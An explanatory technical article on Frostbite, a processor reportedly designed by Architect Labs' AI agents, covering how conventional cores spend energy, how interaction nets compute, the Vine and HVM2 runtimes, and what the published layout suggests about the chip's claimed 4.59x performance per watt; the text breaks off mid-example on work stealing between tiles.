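# Frostbite, the processor designed by Architect Labs' AI agents: its architecture and what could explain its reported efficiency

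## How a conventional processor core works and where its energy goes

Frostbite is a general-purpose processor design from Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto. *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), the company's 18 November announcement, reports that its AI agents produced everything from the compiler to the chip layout, and that the design has 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core. Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, graphs that compute by local rewriting. Nobody has manufactured it yet, so it is unclear how much of the reported figure comes from the design and how much from the way the company tested it. Judging either requires some understanding of how a conventional core uses energy.

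### Instructions, registers and the clock

A processor core is a circuit that carries out simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, copying a number from memory, or jumping to another part of the program if a number is zero. The instruction set defines which instructions a core accepts and the pattern of bits that represents each one. Most PCs use the x86 instruction set and nearly all phones use Arm. RISC-V is an open alternative that researchers favour because anyone may build a core for it. Programmers usually write in a language such as C++, and a program called a compiler translates their code into instructions from a particular set. A program compiled for x86 will not run directly on an Arm core, and a processor with a new instruction set, like Frostbite, needs its own compiler.

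The core keeps the numbers it is using in registers, a few dozen storage slots inside the core. Everything else is in memory. A load instruction copies a number from memory into a register, and a store instruction copies a number from a register to memory.

A clock signal keeps the circuit in step. At 1 gigahertz it ticks a billion times a second, and each tick begins a new cycle. Most cores divide the work of an instruction into stages rather than finish it in one cycle. They keep a different instruction in each stage, as on an assembly line, in an arrangement called a pipeline. CVA6S+, an open-source RISC-V core that Fu, Tedeschi and colleagues developed from an earlier design, has six stages (*Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores*, 2025). The first two fetch instructions from memory. The other four, in order, decode them, issue them (send them to the unit that will do the work), execute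 them and write back the results. CVA6S+ is also superscalar, which means it can issue more than one instruction per cycle. It can issue up to two, so engineers call it a dual-issue core.

### What happens when an instruction must wait

A second issue slot helps only when two instructions are ready at once. *Efficient Instruction Scheduling using Real-time Load Delay Tracking* (Diavastos and Carlson, 2021) traces a loop cycle by cycle, and the six instructions below are a simplified version of it. As in the paper's example, a load takes four cycles to deliver its value and an addition takes one. Unlike the paper's core, which issues one instruction per cycle, the cores here issue two, at most one of which may be a load.

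| Instruction | Needs the result of | Cycle of issue, in-order core | Cycle of issue, out-of-order core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load *a* into r1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Add r4 to r1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3. Store r1 to memory | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4. Load *b* into r2 | – | 6 | 2 |
| 5. Load *c* into r3 | – | 7 | 3 |
| 6. Add r2 to r3 | 4 and 5 | 11 | 7 |

An in-order core starts instructions in the order the program lists them. Here it issues the first load and then stops, because instruction 2 needs a value that will not arrive until cycle 5. Instructions 4 and 5 do not depend on that value, but they come later in the list, so they wait too. The last addition starts in cycle 11. By then the core has filled 6 of 22 issue slots.

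An out-of-order core checks later instructions in the list and issues the other two loads while the first is under way. The last addition starts in cycle 7.

An optimizing compiler could get much the same effect by moving instructions 4 and 5 to the top of the list, but only if it can prove that the store in instruction 3 never writes to the location that 4 or 5 reads. In a language like C++, it often cannot. It also does not know in advance how long each load will take. The out-of-order core determines both while the program runs. Architect Labs argues for a different model of computation on the grounds that mainstream languages hide the dependencies between parts of a program, so the hardware needs circuits to find them again.

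Those circuits are substantial. A scheduler holds the waiting instructions and checks every cycle which ones have their inputs. The next pass through the loop will write to r1 again, so renaming circuits assign the second r1 to a different physical register, which lets the two passes overlap. Load and store queues compare addresses to catch a load that has run ahead of an earlier store to the same address. A reorder buffer records the original instruction order and makes results final in that order, so the core can discard work cleanly after an error or a wrong guess. A branch predictor makes these guesses, estimating which way the program will jump before the core has worked it out. In-order cores also have a branch predictor, but a core with many instructions in flight usually has a bigger one because it loses more from a wrong guess.

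Fu and colleagues give sizes for two real designs. The in-order core that CVA6S+ builds on has an 8-entry buffer for instructions in flight, 32 physical integer registers, and queues for 2 loads and 4 stores. The C910, an out-of-order RISC-V core from Alibaba's chip division, has a 64-entry reorder buffer that can hold up to 192 instructions, 96 integer registers, and queues for 16 loads and 12 stores. Its main branch-history table has 32,000 entries, compared with 128 in the in-order core. Reordering doesn't account for all of the difference, since the C910 also decodes three instructions per cycle and has a pipeline twice as long.

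### Caches and shared memory

The load in the example takes four cycles, but a load that has to go to main memory, which is on separate chips, can take hundreds. To avoid most of these slow loads, a processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, small memories on the same chip as the core. The level-one (L1) cache is next to the pipeline and typically holds tens of kilobytes, with one part for instructions and another for data. The level-two and level-three caches are larger, further away and slower. If the L1 cache lacks an item (a miss), the request goes to the next level, and to main memory only if every level misses.

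Caches create a problem when several cores share memory. Suppose two cores each have a copy of a variable with value 5. If the first core writes 6 to its copy, the second still reads 5 from its own, and the program goes wrong for a reason not visible in its code. The hardware prevents this with a set of rules called a coherence protocol. Usually, a core must obtain sole ownership of a block of memory before writing to it. Every other cache then discards its copy, so the second core's next read fetches the new value.

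The hardware therefore has to track the state of each block, send messages across the chip, and sometimes make a core wait for the replies. Architect Labs argues that deep caches and coherence use area and power and scale poorly as the number of cores grows. That is a reasonable criticism of large multicore chips, but a core running one program by itself causes very little coherence traffic, so avoiding coherence saves much less energy when the comparison is with a single core.

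### From a circuit description to an efficiency figure

Engineers first describe a new core in RTL (register-transfer level), code that specifies what each storage element takes in at each clock tick. A synthesis tool turns the RTL into a network of logic gates, chosen from a library specific to one manufacturing process. A second tool positions the gates and draws the wires between them. The result is a GDS file, which contains the shapes of every layer of the chip and which a factory can use to make it. Manufacturing processes are labelled by "node", such as 45 nm or 7 nm. Smaller numbers mean newer processes with smaller transistors.

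Pre-silicon figures are those obtained before the chip is manufactured, and their quality varies a lot. Fu and colleagues took their cores all the way to layout in a 22 nm process, simulated the layouts for 30,000 cycles of each test program, and fed the recorded switching into a power-analysis tool. Other teams stop earlier. *Open the box of digital neuromorphic processor* (2023) takes its energy figures from a tool that estimates power directly from RTL, to within 15% of "sign-off" power. Sign-off power is itself an estimate, the last one before manufacture, so the 15% does not show how close the tool comes to measured power.

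Two ratios summarise the results. Performance per watt is the work done per second divided by the power drawn. A watt is one joule per second, so this equals the work done per joule. Performance per area is the work done per second divided by the chip area used, which matters because area largely determines what a chip costs to make. Suppose that core A runs a test program 100 times a second, draws 0.5 watts and covers 0.5 mm². That is 200 runs per joule, and 200 runs per second per mm². Core B runs the program 80 times a second, draws 0.1 watts and covers 0.2 mm². That is 800 runs per joule, and 400 runs per second per mm². Core B is slower than core A, but has four times the performance per watt and twice the performance per area.

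Both ratios can vary for the same design. According to DeHon's university lecture *Energy* (2017), the energy of switching a circuit is proportional to αCV², where α is the fraction of the circuit that switches, C is its capacitance (the charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt) and V is the supply voltage. Lowering the voltage by 10% saves 19% of the switching energy but makes the transistors slower. A designer can thus improve performance per watt by giving up speed, so a comparison between two cores means little unless the process, voltage and clock rate are known for both.

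DeHon reproduces measurements of two Arm cores made in the same 28 nm process. A simple integer instruction uses 50 to 80 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) on the in-order Cortex-A7 and 200 to 450 pJ on the out-of-order Cortex-A15, roughly four or five times as much. Fu and colleagues compared the out-of-order C910 with the in-order CVA6S+, holding the process, the tools and the compiled programs constant, and found no gap that large. At the same 900 MHz target, the C910 took 1.66 times the area of CVA6S+ and averaged 1.61 instructions per cycle across the test programs, against 0.94. CVA6S+ did more work per unit of area, but it did more work per joule only at low clock rates. In designs for more than 500 MHz, the C910 did more work per joule because the in-order core's short pipeline needed fast, power-hungry transistors to reach the target clock rate. This comparison is much better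 controlled, and it suggests that a good part of the gap between the two Arm cores comes from differences other than out-of-order execution.

Reordering instructions still takes energy. Diavastos and Carlson replaced the scheduler of an out-of-order core with simpler queues and kept 86.2% of the performance with 30% less power, or about 1.2 times the performance per watt. *CG-OoO* (2016) describes a more thorough redesign that cut energy per cycle by 48% on average, mainly in branch prediction, renaming, issue, register access and the step that makes results final. But Architect Labs compared Frostbite with a simple in-order core, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). That core has no large out-of-order scheduler, so Frostbite's reported advantage can't come from removing one. Most of the core's energy must go to handling instructions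 and moving data.

### What an addition, an instruction and a memory read cost

Energy estimates usually start from figures that Mark Horowitz of Stanford University presented in 2014 for a 45 nm process. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) lists them alongside the 7 nm figures that Google published in 2021. Horowitz put a cache access at 10 to 100 pJ, depending on the cache's size. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) has a 45 nm table for particular sizes, but it covers plain on-chip memories without the extra circuits that a cache needs.

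| Operation | Process | Energy (pJ) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer addition | 45 nm | 0.1 | Lee and Bruck |
| 32-bit integer addition | 7 nm | 0.03 | Lee and Bruck |
| One whole integer instruction, Cortex-A7 | 28 nm | 50–80 | DeHon |
| 64-bit read, 32 KB on-chip memory | 45 nm | 26 | *Dark Memory* |
| 64-bit read, 256 KB on-chip memory | 45 nm | 47 | *Dark Memory* |
| 64-bit access to main memory | 45 nm | 1,300–2,600 | Lee and Bruck |
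| 64-bit access to main memory | 7 nm | 1,300 | Lee and Bruck |

On the Cortex-A7, an instruction that performs an addition uses hundreds of times as much energy as the addition itself, because the core must also fetch and decode the instruction, read the registers, write the result and drive the clock throughout. The ratio varies between cores, and DeHon uses 100 as a rule of thumb.

Much of the overhead comes from fetching instructions. *Reducing Instruction-Fetch Energy in RISC-V for Embedded AI Processing* (2026) breaks down the energy of a small RISC-V processor running an image-recognition network. Instruction memory took 40.2% of the total, the arithmetic unit 18% and data memory 16.6%. Dividing the total by the number of fetches gives about 16 pJ per instruction, well below the Cortex-A7's figure, as expected for a much simpler core. The researchers then added a small memory that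 holds 32 instructions and kept the program's busiest loops in it. The processor did the same arithmetic but read most of its instructions from this smaller, closer memory, which cut instruction-memory energy by 85.9% and total energy by 35.5% with almost no change in running time.

Specialised chips go further in this direction. Google's processors for neural networks pass numbers directly between neighbouring multipliers in a grid. According to *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), they reuse each fetched value more than a hundred times and cut the overhead per computation more than tenfold. This works because matrix multiplication is very regular, and a general-purpose core cannot count on its programs being so regular.

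Sending a bit means charging a wire, whose capacitance grows in proportion to its length. Reading from a larger memory therefore takes more energy because the wires inside it are longer, and reading from main memory takes more still because it is off the chip. Newer manufacturing processes have reduced the energy of arithmetic more than that of moving data. McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, reports from Google's paper that between 45 nm and 7 nm the energy of an on-chip memory read fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4, and that of a given length of wire by a factor of less than 2. The energy of an integer addition fell by a factor of more than 3. The energy of an access to ordinary main memory did not fall, so it rose from about 13,000 times that of an addition to about 43,000 times. Stacking memory chips right beside the processor reduces the energy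 of an access to 250–450 pJ, according to Lee and Bruck, which is still enough for some 10,000 additions.

Keeping data on the chip saves far more energy than keeping it close to the core that uses it. *MemPool* (2023) describes a design in which 256 small cores share 1,024 banks of on-chip memory. A core uses 1.8 times as much energy to access a distant bank as a nearby one, but even crossing the entire design takes only 29% more energy than a multiply-and-add instruction.

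## Interaction nets, the model of computation that Frostbite runs

An interaction net is a graph, a set of nodes joined by wires. A computer runs it by replacing one small part of the graph after another until there is nothing left to replace. It has no instruction list and no shared memory, unlike a conventional program, which is a list of instructions that read and write shared registers and memory. Yves Lafont, a French mathematician, introduced the model in *Interaction Nets*, a paper for the 1990 Principles of Programming Languages conference. He took the idea from linear logic, in which a proof must use each assumption exactly once. Interaction nets restrict the use of values in a similar way.

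### Nodes, ports and rules

Every node has a symbol, which identifies what kind of node it is, and a fixed number of ports, the points where wires attach. One port is the principal port, and any others are auxiliary. Each port takes one wire, and each wire joins two ports or has a loose end. A net connects to whatever surrounds it through its loose ends.

Two nodes form an active pair when a wire joins their principal ports. A rewriting rule gives the small net that replaces an active pair whose nodes have particular symbols, and each replacement is called an interaction. Lafont's definition requires the new net to have the same loose ends as the pair, so that it fits into the gap, and allows at most one rule for any two symbols, so that there is never a choice about how to rewrite a pair.

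*An Implementation Model for Interaction Nets* (2015) describes interaction nets as a very constrained form of graph rewriting. In general graph rewriting, a rule can apply to a pattern of any size, and finding where the pattern occurs can take a lot of work. In an interaction net, the only pattern is a wire with a principal port at each end.

The usual first example is addition of whole numbers in unary notation, which needs three symbols. Z stands for zero and has only a principal port. S stands for "one more than" and has a principal port and one auxiliary port, which leads to the rest of the number. The number 2 is therefore S(S(Z)), a chain of three nodes. The third symbol, Add, has its principal port connected to the first number. One auxiliary port connects to the second number and the other to wherever the result should go. There are two rules:

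- **Add and S.** The S moves to the result side of the Add, and the Add connects to the rest of the first number. In arithmetic, (1 + a) + b = 1 + (a + b).
- **Add and Z.** Both nodes disappear, and the wire from the second number joins the wire to the result. In arithmetic, 0 + b = b.

Adding 2 and 1 takes three interactions:

| Interaction | Active pair | Net afterwards | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
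| Start | – | Add(S(S(Z)), S(Z)) | 6 |
| 1 | Add and S | S(Add(S(Z), S(Z))) | 6 |
| 2 | Add and S | S(S(Add(Z, S(Z)))) | 6 |
| 3 | Add and Z | S(S(S(Z))) | 4 |

The Add works through the first number one S at a time, and the last interaction attaches the second number, unchanged, to the end of the chain.

### Why the order of interactions does not matter

A node has only one principal port, and that port has only one wire, so a node can belong to at most one active pair.

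Suppose a net contains two active pairs, P and Q. Rewriting P removes its two nodes and reconnects the wires that led to their auxiliary ports. Q's nodes stay in place, with the same wire between their principal ports, so Q is still an active pair and the same rule applies to it. Rewriting the two pairs in either order therefore gives the same net.

It follows that any two complete runs of the same net produce the same final net in the same number of interactions. Suppose the first run starts by rewriting the active pair P. The second run must also rewrite P at some point, because nothing else can remove P and a run is not complete while an active pair remains. P was active from the start, so in the second run its rewrite can trade places with the interaction just before it, then with the one before that, until it comes first. No swap changes the final net or the number of interactions. Both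 runs now start the same way, and repeating the procedure matches their second interactions, then their third, and so on to the end.

Conventional programs have no such guarantee, so an out-of-order core has to check for conflicts before it reorders instructions. With an interaction net, hardware can rewrite any active pair as soon as it appears.

If a program contains two separate additions, 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, the first takes three interactions and the second takes two. A machine that does one interaction at a time needs five steps to finish both, while a machine that rewrites every active pair at once needs three.

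Suppose a third Add, the "top" one, then sums the two results. At the start its principal port leads to the result port of the first addition, which is an auxiliary port, so it is not part of an active pair. As soon as the first addition produces an S, that changes:

| Step | 2 + 1 | 1 + 2 | Top Add | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add and S | Add and S | – | 2 |
| 2 | Add and S | Add and Z | Add and S | 3 |
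| 3 | Add and Z | – | Add and S | 2 |
| 4 | – | – | Add and S | 1 |
| 5 | – | – | Add and Z | 1 |

The top Add starts work in step 2, before either of its inputs is complete, and nobody had to program this overlap. The nine interactions have a critical path of five steps, so on average 1.8 interactions are ready at each step.

Interaction nets expose whatever parallelism an algorithm has but can't add any, and some nets have none. A single unary addition never has more than one active pair, so adding a million to 1 takes a million and one steps on any hardware. *Towards a GPU-based implementation of interaction nets* (2014) reports that some nets can have hundreds of thousands of active pairs at once, while others are inherently sequential. Mackie and Sato (2016) also found both kinds in their case studies in *Parallel Evaluation of Interaction Nets*.

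Active pairs can share a wire, though not a node. In step 2 above, the top Add interacts with an S whose auxiliary port is connected to the result port of the Add for 2 + 1. Both interactions reconnect that wire, one at each end. This is harmless in theory, but two processors doing it at the same moment could overwrite each other's change. Architect Labs describes every step as local, which is strictly true of nodes, but the wires between neighbouring pairs still need some coordination.

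### Copying and discarding values

A wire has two ends, so a value goes from the place that produces it to exactly one place that uses it. Many other graph representations of programs lack this property, called linearity. In a term graph, for example, several edges may lead to the same node (Kahl, *A Simple Parallel Implementation of Interaction Nets in Haskell*, 2015), so an expression that uses *v* twice can have two edges to a single *v*.

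In an interaction net, a program that uses a value twice has to copy it with a duplicator node. The duplicator's principal port connects to the value, and its two auxiliary ports lead to the two places that use it. When the duplicator forms an active pair with an S, the rule puts one S on each output and connects the duplicator to the rest of the number. When it reaches the Z, the rule replaces the duplicator and the Z with two Zs. Copying the number 3 takes four interactions and turns four number nodes into eight.

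A program that ignores a value has to remove it with an eraser node, which has only a principal port. When an eraser interacts with an S, it leaves an eraser connected to the rest of the number, and when it interacts with a Z, it leaves nothing. These interactions free the memory that held the value. Languages such as Java and Haskell instead rely on a garbage collector, a part of the runtime that searches memory for data the program can no longer reach.

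The company's claim that Frostbite can do without coherent caches is based on linearity. A duplicator produces two separate values with one user each, and changing one does not affect the other, so a coherence protocol would have nothing to synchronize. But linearity is a disadvantage when many parts of a program read the same large table. Instructions on a conventional core can read the same address without copying anything. In a linear model, the program must either copy the table, which takes time and memory, or pass it from one user to the next, which makes the users wait their turn and lengthens the critical path.

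### Interaction combinators

Lafont's 1990 model lets each programmer invent symbols and rules, as in the addition example. Lafont (1997), in *Interaction Combinators*, showed that a fixed system of three symbols and six rules is enough to be a universal model of distributed computation. In slides for a Paris seminar, Lafont (2009), in *Calculs de diagrammes et combinateurs d'interaction*, names the three as the constructor, the duplicator and the eraser. There are six ways to pair three symbols, counting a symbol with itself, hence six rules, and they fall into three types:

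- **Annihilation.** Two nodes with the same symbol disappear, and the wires on their auxiliary ports join up.
- **Commutation.** A constructor and a duplicator pass through each other. The result has two of each, so two nodes become four.
- **Erasure.** An eraser and either of the other two leave an eraser on each auxiliary wire.

Function calls use annihilation. One constructor represents the function, with auxiliary ports for its parameter and its body. Another represents the call, with auxiliary ports for the argument and the result. When the two annihilate, the argument's wire joins the parameter's and the body's wire joins the result's, so the call is complete in one interaction.

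Building everything from the combinators alone would be impractical. XXIIVV's *interaction nets*, an introduction for non-academics, shows that even "true" and "false" are small nets of several nodes. Practical systems therefore start from the combinators and add special nodes for numbers, arithmetic and named pieces of program.

### The five-queens example

Architect Labs illustrates the model with the problem of placing five queens on a five-by-five board so that none attacks another. A sequential C++ program tries one placement at a time. Architect Labs reports that the same search, run as an interaction net, takes 3,183 interactions and has a critical path of 262 steps. Dividing the interactions by the steps gives an average of about 12 interactions ready per step.

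The net can try a queen on the first and second squares of a row at the same time, because whether one placement leads to a solution does not depend on the outcome of the other. A C++ programmer could also have separate threads explore separate branches of the search, but would need to divide up the work by hand. For a search this small, starting and coordinating the threads would probably take longer than the search itself.

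Twelve interactions per step is an average. The search starts from an empty board, so presumably few interactions are available in the first steps and many more than 12 later. Twelve is also the largest speedup that parallelism could give, because even unlimited hardware would need 262 steps, a twelfth as many as doing the interactions one at a time. The calculation assumes that every interaction takes one step and ignores the time needed to hand out work and move data.

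The company gives no instruction count for the C++ program, so the figures aren't enough to compare the net with it. If the C++ program needed 3,000 simple instructions, the net would be doing a similar amount of work in a more parallel form. If it needed 1,000, part of the parallelism would offset the net's extra work.

### Vine, a language that compiles to interaction nets

Very few people would write an interaction net by hand. Architect Labs cites Vine as a language that turns ordinary-looking programs into nets. PLDB, a database of programming languages, dates Vine to 2024 in its entry *Vine*, and the language's own project page still calls it experimental. According to InfoQ's *New Programming Language Vine Based on Interaction Nets* (2025), Vine is statically typed, so the compiler checks what kind of data each variable holds. Programs can be functional, built from functions that return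 new values, or imperative, with variables that change as the program runs. A reader in the Hacker News thread *Vine* thought the language looked at first like slightly modified Rust, a popular systems language.

Translating an imperative program into an interaction net is simple in principle, even though the model has no shared memory. For a statement like "x = x + 1", the wire carrying the old x leads into an addition, and the wire that comes out carries the new x. Later statements that use x connect to the new wire, so the variable has no fixed place in memory that two parts of the program could both write to.

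The compiler translates Vine into Ivy, a low-level language that describes nets directly. Ivy has an eraser, but it replaces Lafont's constructor and duplicator with a theoretically unlimited number of combinators, distinguished by their labels. Vine's *Ivy's Interaction System* explains that two combinators with the same label annihilate and two with different labels commute.

Unary arithmetic would be impractical for real programs, so Ivy has extrinsic nodes, which stand for things outside the net. An extrinsic value has only a principal port and can hold an ordinary binary number. An extrinsic function represents an outside operation, such as printing a character. The example in Vine's *Ivy Overview* prints "i" and then "v" by passing a single input-output value through one printing node and then another. The second node can't act until the value reaches it, so the letters print in the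 right order even though interactions can generally happen in any order.

**Loops.** Ivy programs consist of named nets. A node can stand for a whole named net, which expands in the node's place when an interaction requires it. Since a net has no instruction to jump back to, a loop can be a named net that contains a node referring to itself. The values of the loop's variables arrive on the net's wires. If the loop has finished, the net sends them out. Otherwise, it passes updated values to a new expansion of itself. The next pass can begin as soon as the values it needs are ready, perhaps before the current pass ends. However, every pass has to build its nodes again, whereas a conventional core reruns the same stored instructions.

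**Arrays.** In a conventional memory, a program can read element 700 of an array with one load, because its address is easy to calculate. A node has only a few ports, so a net built from combinators must store an array as a linked structure. In a balanced binary tree of 1,024 elements, reaching any one of them means passing through ten levels of nodes. A runtime can avoid this by providing arrays as a special kind of node. Linearity gives each array a single user, so the runtime can safely change it in place because no other part of the program relies on the old contents.

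Vine's *IVM Overview* describes how the Interaction Virtual Machine (IVM), Vine's runtime, executes interaction nets on an ordinary processor. The runtime first converts each named net into a list of instructions for building it, such as creating a node or linking two ports. Execution starts with one active pair, made up of a node for the main program and the input-output value. Expanding the main program creates more active pairs, and the runtime rewrites pairs until none remain.

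### What an interaction costs

A conventional core adds two numbers already in registers with one instruction, but an interaction has to take nodes apart and build new ones. *An Implementation Model for Interaction Nets* attributes most of the computational work to building the replacement.

Victor Taelin describes HVM2, a runtime from the Higher Order Company, in a paper published with the software on Docs.rs as *hvm 2.0.22*. HVM2 stores a node as two 32-bit ports. It doesn't need to store the principal port, because whichever port connects to the node already holds its address and type. For a commutation, HVM2 reserves space, reads the two old nodes, writes four new ones, creates four entries for the wires between them, and then connects the four outside wires. Each of these outside connections must be atomic, meaning that no other thread can intervene halfway through, because neighbouring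 pairs can share a wire.

Nearly all of that is memory traffic. In a 45 nm process, reading 64 bits from a 32 KB on-chip memory takes at least 200 times as much energy as a 32-bit addition. The traffic is also hard to speed up. A node's ports contain the addresses of the next nodes, so the processor must finish one read before it has the address for the next, and after many rewrites the nodes may be scattered across memory.

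Copying a large structure adds to the total number of interactions, because each node in it takes a separate interaction to duplicate. HVM2 has shortcuts for the most common cases. It copies a number in one interaction and a named net in a single pass.

Copying functions causes a subtler problem. Two duplicators of the same kind annihilate when their principal ports connect, which is correct only if they belong to the same act of copying. HVM2 has only one kind of duplicator, so it can give wrong answers when a program copies a function that itself copies another function. Taelin's example is a calculation of 2² with numbers represented as functions. One remedy is to use more kinds of duplicator, which Ivy's labels can provide. Another is to add bookkeeping nodes, which Taelin says would make HVM2 about ten times slower.

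HVM2 also rewrites every active pair, including those whose results the program will never use. Taelin gives the example of a function that returns 0 if x is 0, and otherwise calls itself with x − 1. If it is written in the obvious way, it never stops, because HVM2 keeps expanding the recursive call without waiting for the result of the test. The programmer or compiler has to put the two branches into separate named nets, which HVM2 expands only when it reaches them. The order of interactions can't change the result of a net that finishes, but the programmer or compiler still has to make sure that it finishes without too much useless work.

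### How fast software runtimes are

Taelin reports these speeds for HVM2. Ecosyste.ms' *Higher-order Virtual Machine 2 (HVM2)* lists the last code change as September 2024, so the figures probably date from around then.

| Hardware | Threads | Million interactions per second | Per thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M3 Max processor | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Apple M3 Max processor | 16 | 5,200 | 325 |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics processor | 32,768 | 74,000 | 2.3 |

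Sixteen threads are 13 times as fast as one, which is good for a program that nobody has divided into threads by hand. Kahl pointed out in 2015 that the parallelism in interaction nets is very fine-grained, so it is not obvious how to distribute the work. HVM2 uses work stealing, in which each thread keeps its own collection of active pairs and takes one from a neighbour when it runs out. It takes the oldest pair, which is more likely to lead to a long stretch of independent work.

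The graphics processor's figure is a peak, measured on a program that applies the same operation throughout a large tree. A sorting program with a less regular structure ran at only 1,300 million interactions per second at first. Threads on a graphics processor run in groups that execute the same instruction at the same time, but HVM2 was giving the threads in a group different kinds of work. After Taelin marked the function calls suitable for sharing, the speed rose to 12,000 million.

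Interactions per second don't measure useful work, so a comparison with GHC, the main compiler for the functional language Haskell, is more informative. On a single thread, Taelin puts HVM2 at about five times slower than GHC, and up to 100 times slower for programs with loops and mutable arrays, which HVM2 lacked. If the 13-fold gain from 16 threads carried over to those programs, HVM2 with 16 threads would be 2.6 times as fast as GHC with one in the ordinary case, and about eight times slower in the worst case. Either way, it would almost certainly do less work per joule, because it would keep many more cores busy. Taelin attributes part of the gap to an immature compiler, so these figures overstate how much the model itself slows programs down. Still, Frostbite's hardware would have to use far less energy per interaction than HVM2 does before the model could save any energy.

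A large out-of-order core in the M3 Max runs at about 4 GHz, so at 400 million interactions per second it spends roughly ten clock cycles on each one. Much of that time goes to reading, writing and linking nodes with general-purpose instructions. A circuit designed for interactions could do several of these operations at once.

Memory may be the harder problem. A reader commenting on LWN (2025), a Linux news site, argued that poor locality holds interaction nets back on current machines, and that a specialised graph-reduction machine might do better. One of Taelin's experiments supports the point about locality. Each block of 128 threads on the RTX 4090 has direct use of a small on-chip memory. Taelin changed HVM2 to create new nodes there, with space for 64 nodes per thread, instead of in the graphics processor's main memory. In a stress test, this roughly quadrupled the speed, from about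 13,000 million to 54,000 million interactions per second. When one of those nodes becomes connected to something outside the block, HVM2 has to create a stand-in for it in main memory, so the gain depends on how much of a program's work stays within a block.

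## What has been published about Frostbite's hardware

Frostbite is a four-by-four grid of tiles. Each tile rewrites active pairs and keeps its data in nearby memory. HVM2 also gained speed from nearby memory, but it runs on general-purpose circuits, while Frostbite has its own circuits.

Dosi (2026) points out in *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* that the design exists only as a model and a 7 nm layout, and that all the company's measurements come from simulation. A layout is still much better evidence than a block diagram. It fixes the position of every gate and wire, so the area is close to final, but the clock rate and power are still estimates.

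### Tiles, quads and memory

*AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Frostbite quad as a two-by-two block of tiles with four L3 cache nodes. The full grid has four quads. Chip designers have built grids of tiles for decades, usually with a complete conventional core in each tile. Each core runs its own list of instructions, and a programmer or compiler has to decide what each one does. Frostbite's tiles can all work on different parts of one net.

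To run interaction nets, a tile needs memory for nodes, a place to keep active pairs that are waiting, a circuit that finds the rule for two symbols and builds the replacement, and links to other tiles. It almost certainly does binary arithmetic in hardware too, because the company's test programs include matrix multiplication and the SHA-256 hash function, which would take a huge number of interactions if numbers were chains of nodes.

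Architect Labs says the instruction set was built from scratch. A machine for interaction nets can still use instructions. For example, Vine's software runtime stores each named net as a list of instructions for building it, and Frostbite's instructions may serve a similar purpose.

A net too large for the tiles' own memories still has to be stored somewhere, preferably on the chip. This could explain why Frostbite has L3 nodes even though the company argues that small local memories can replace much of a conventional chip's caching. Linearity only removes the need for coherence. The name "L3" also suggests two smaller levels closer to the circuits, presumably inside the tiles.

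A quad can't hold much data. A one-bit memory cell takes up about 0.027 square micrometres in a typical 7 nm process. Faisal puts the area of a quad at 0.792 mm², so a quad made entirely of memory cells would hold about 3.7 megabytes. A real quad also has to fit the logic for four tiles and the circuits that read and write the cells, so its capacity is probably closer to 1 megabyte. A program with more data than that would need the other quads' memory or main memory, which takes far more energy to use.

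A design without cache coherence must also keep tiles from overwriting each other's changes. Caches usually move data in blocks of about 64 bytes, and HVM2's nodes take 8 bytes each. If Frostbite's nodes are the same size, a block could hold eight of them, which might belong to different tiles. Two tiles could then hold copies of the same block and change different nodes in it, and whichever wrote its copy back last would overwrite the other's change. The hardware or the runtime can prevent this by giving each tile its own blocks or by moving single nodes instead of blocks. Both methods are simpler than a full coherence protocol, but they add some overhead.

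The stored definitions of named nets are an easier case. Many tiles may need the same definition, but none changes it, so each can safely keep a copy. The same is true of instructions on a conventional chip.

### Why the clock is slower in the layout

According to Faisal, Frostbite reached 800 MHz at synthesis and 500 MHz in the final layout. At each clock tick, signals leave one set of storage elements and must pass through gates and wires to reach the next set before the following tick. The slowest route limits the clock speed of the whole circuit. A signal has 1.25 nanoseconds to arrive at 800 MHz and 2 nanoseconds at 500 MHz.

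A synthesis tool chooses the gates before their positions are set, so it has to estimate the delay in the wires. The layout tool works with real positions. Some gates that need to be close together end up far apart because there is no room, and some wires have to go around a crowded area or a block of memory. Neighbouring wires also disturb each other's signals, and the clock reaches different parts of the chip at slightly different times, so engineers have to leave a margin. If the gates on the slowest route took 1 nanosecond in both cases, synthesis would have allowed 0.25 nanoseconds for everything else, and the layout would need 1 nanosecond.

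Some drop in clock speed between synthesis and layout is normal, but 37.5% is a lot. The synthesis estimate may have been optimistic, or 500 MHz may have been a target rather than the layout's maximum clock speed. A designer may well prefer a lower clock to avoid the fast, power-hungry transistors that Fu and colleagues' in-order core needed at high clock targets.

The slower clock reduces performance per area proportionally, since the same silicon does 37.5% less work each second. Performance per watt changes much less, because the power used for switching falls along with the clock. It gets slightly worse if nothing else changes, since transistors leak current all the time and each program takes longer to run.

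A 500 MHz clock is also slow for a current processor, at an eighth of the rate of the M3 Max core on which HVM2 performs 400 million interactions per second. A quad's four tiles run 2,000 million cycles per second in total, so they would match that core if each always had an interaction ready and completed one every five cycles. That is about half the cycles the M3 Max core takes, and a plausible target for a circuit designed for the job. But if a program has only one active pair at a time, three tiles are idle and the fourth would need to complete an interaction in little more than a cycle to match the M3 Max core.

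### How work moves between tiles

A tile starts with its own active pairs. According to TechSpot, a tile that runs out takes work from a neighbour, or powers down if no neighbour has any to spare. This is a form of work stealing, which HVM2 does in software. PC Format's *AI zaprojektowało zupełnie nowy procesor* (2026) adds that the arrangement removes the need for a central scheduler and should make larger versions easier to build.

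This could work as follows for the net from the previous section in which a top Add sums the results of 2 + 1 and 1 + 2. Suppose there are two tiles, A and B, and the whole net starts in A. Suppose also, only for illustration, that each interaction takes one step, and so does moving an active pair from one tile to the other.

| Step | Tile A | Tile B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 1, first interaction | Takes the first interaction of 1 + 2 from A |
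| 2 | 2 + 1, second interaction | 1 + 2, first interaction |
| 3 | Top Add, first interaction | 1 + 2, second and last interaction |
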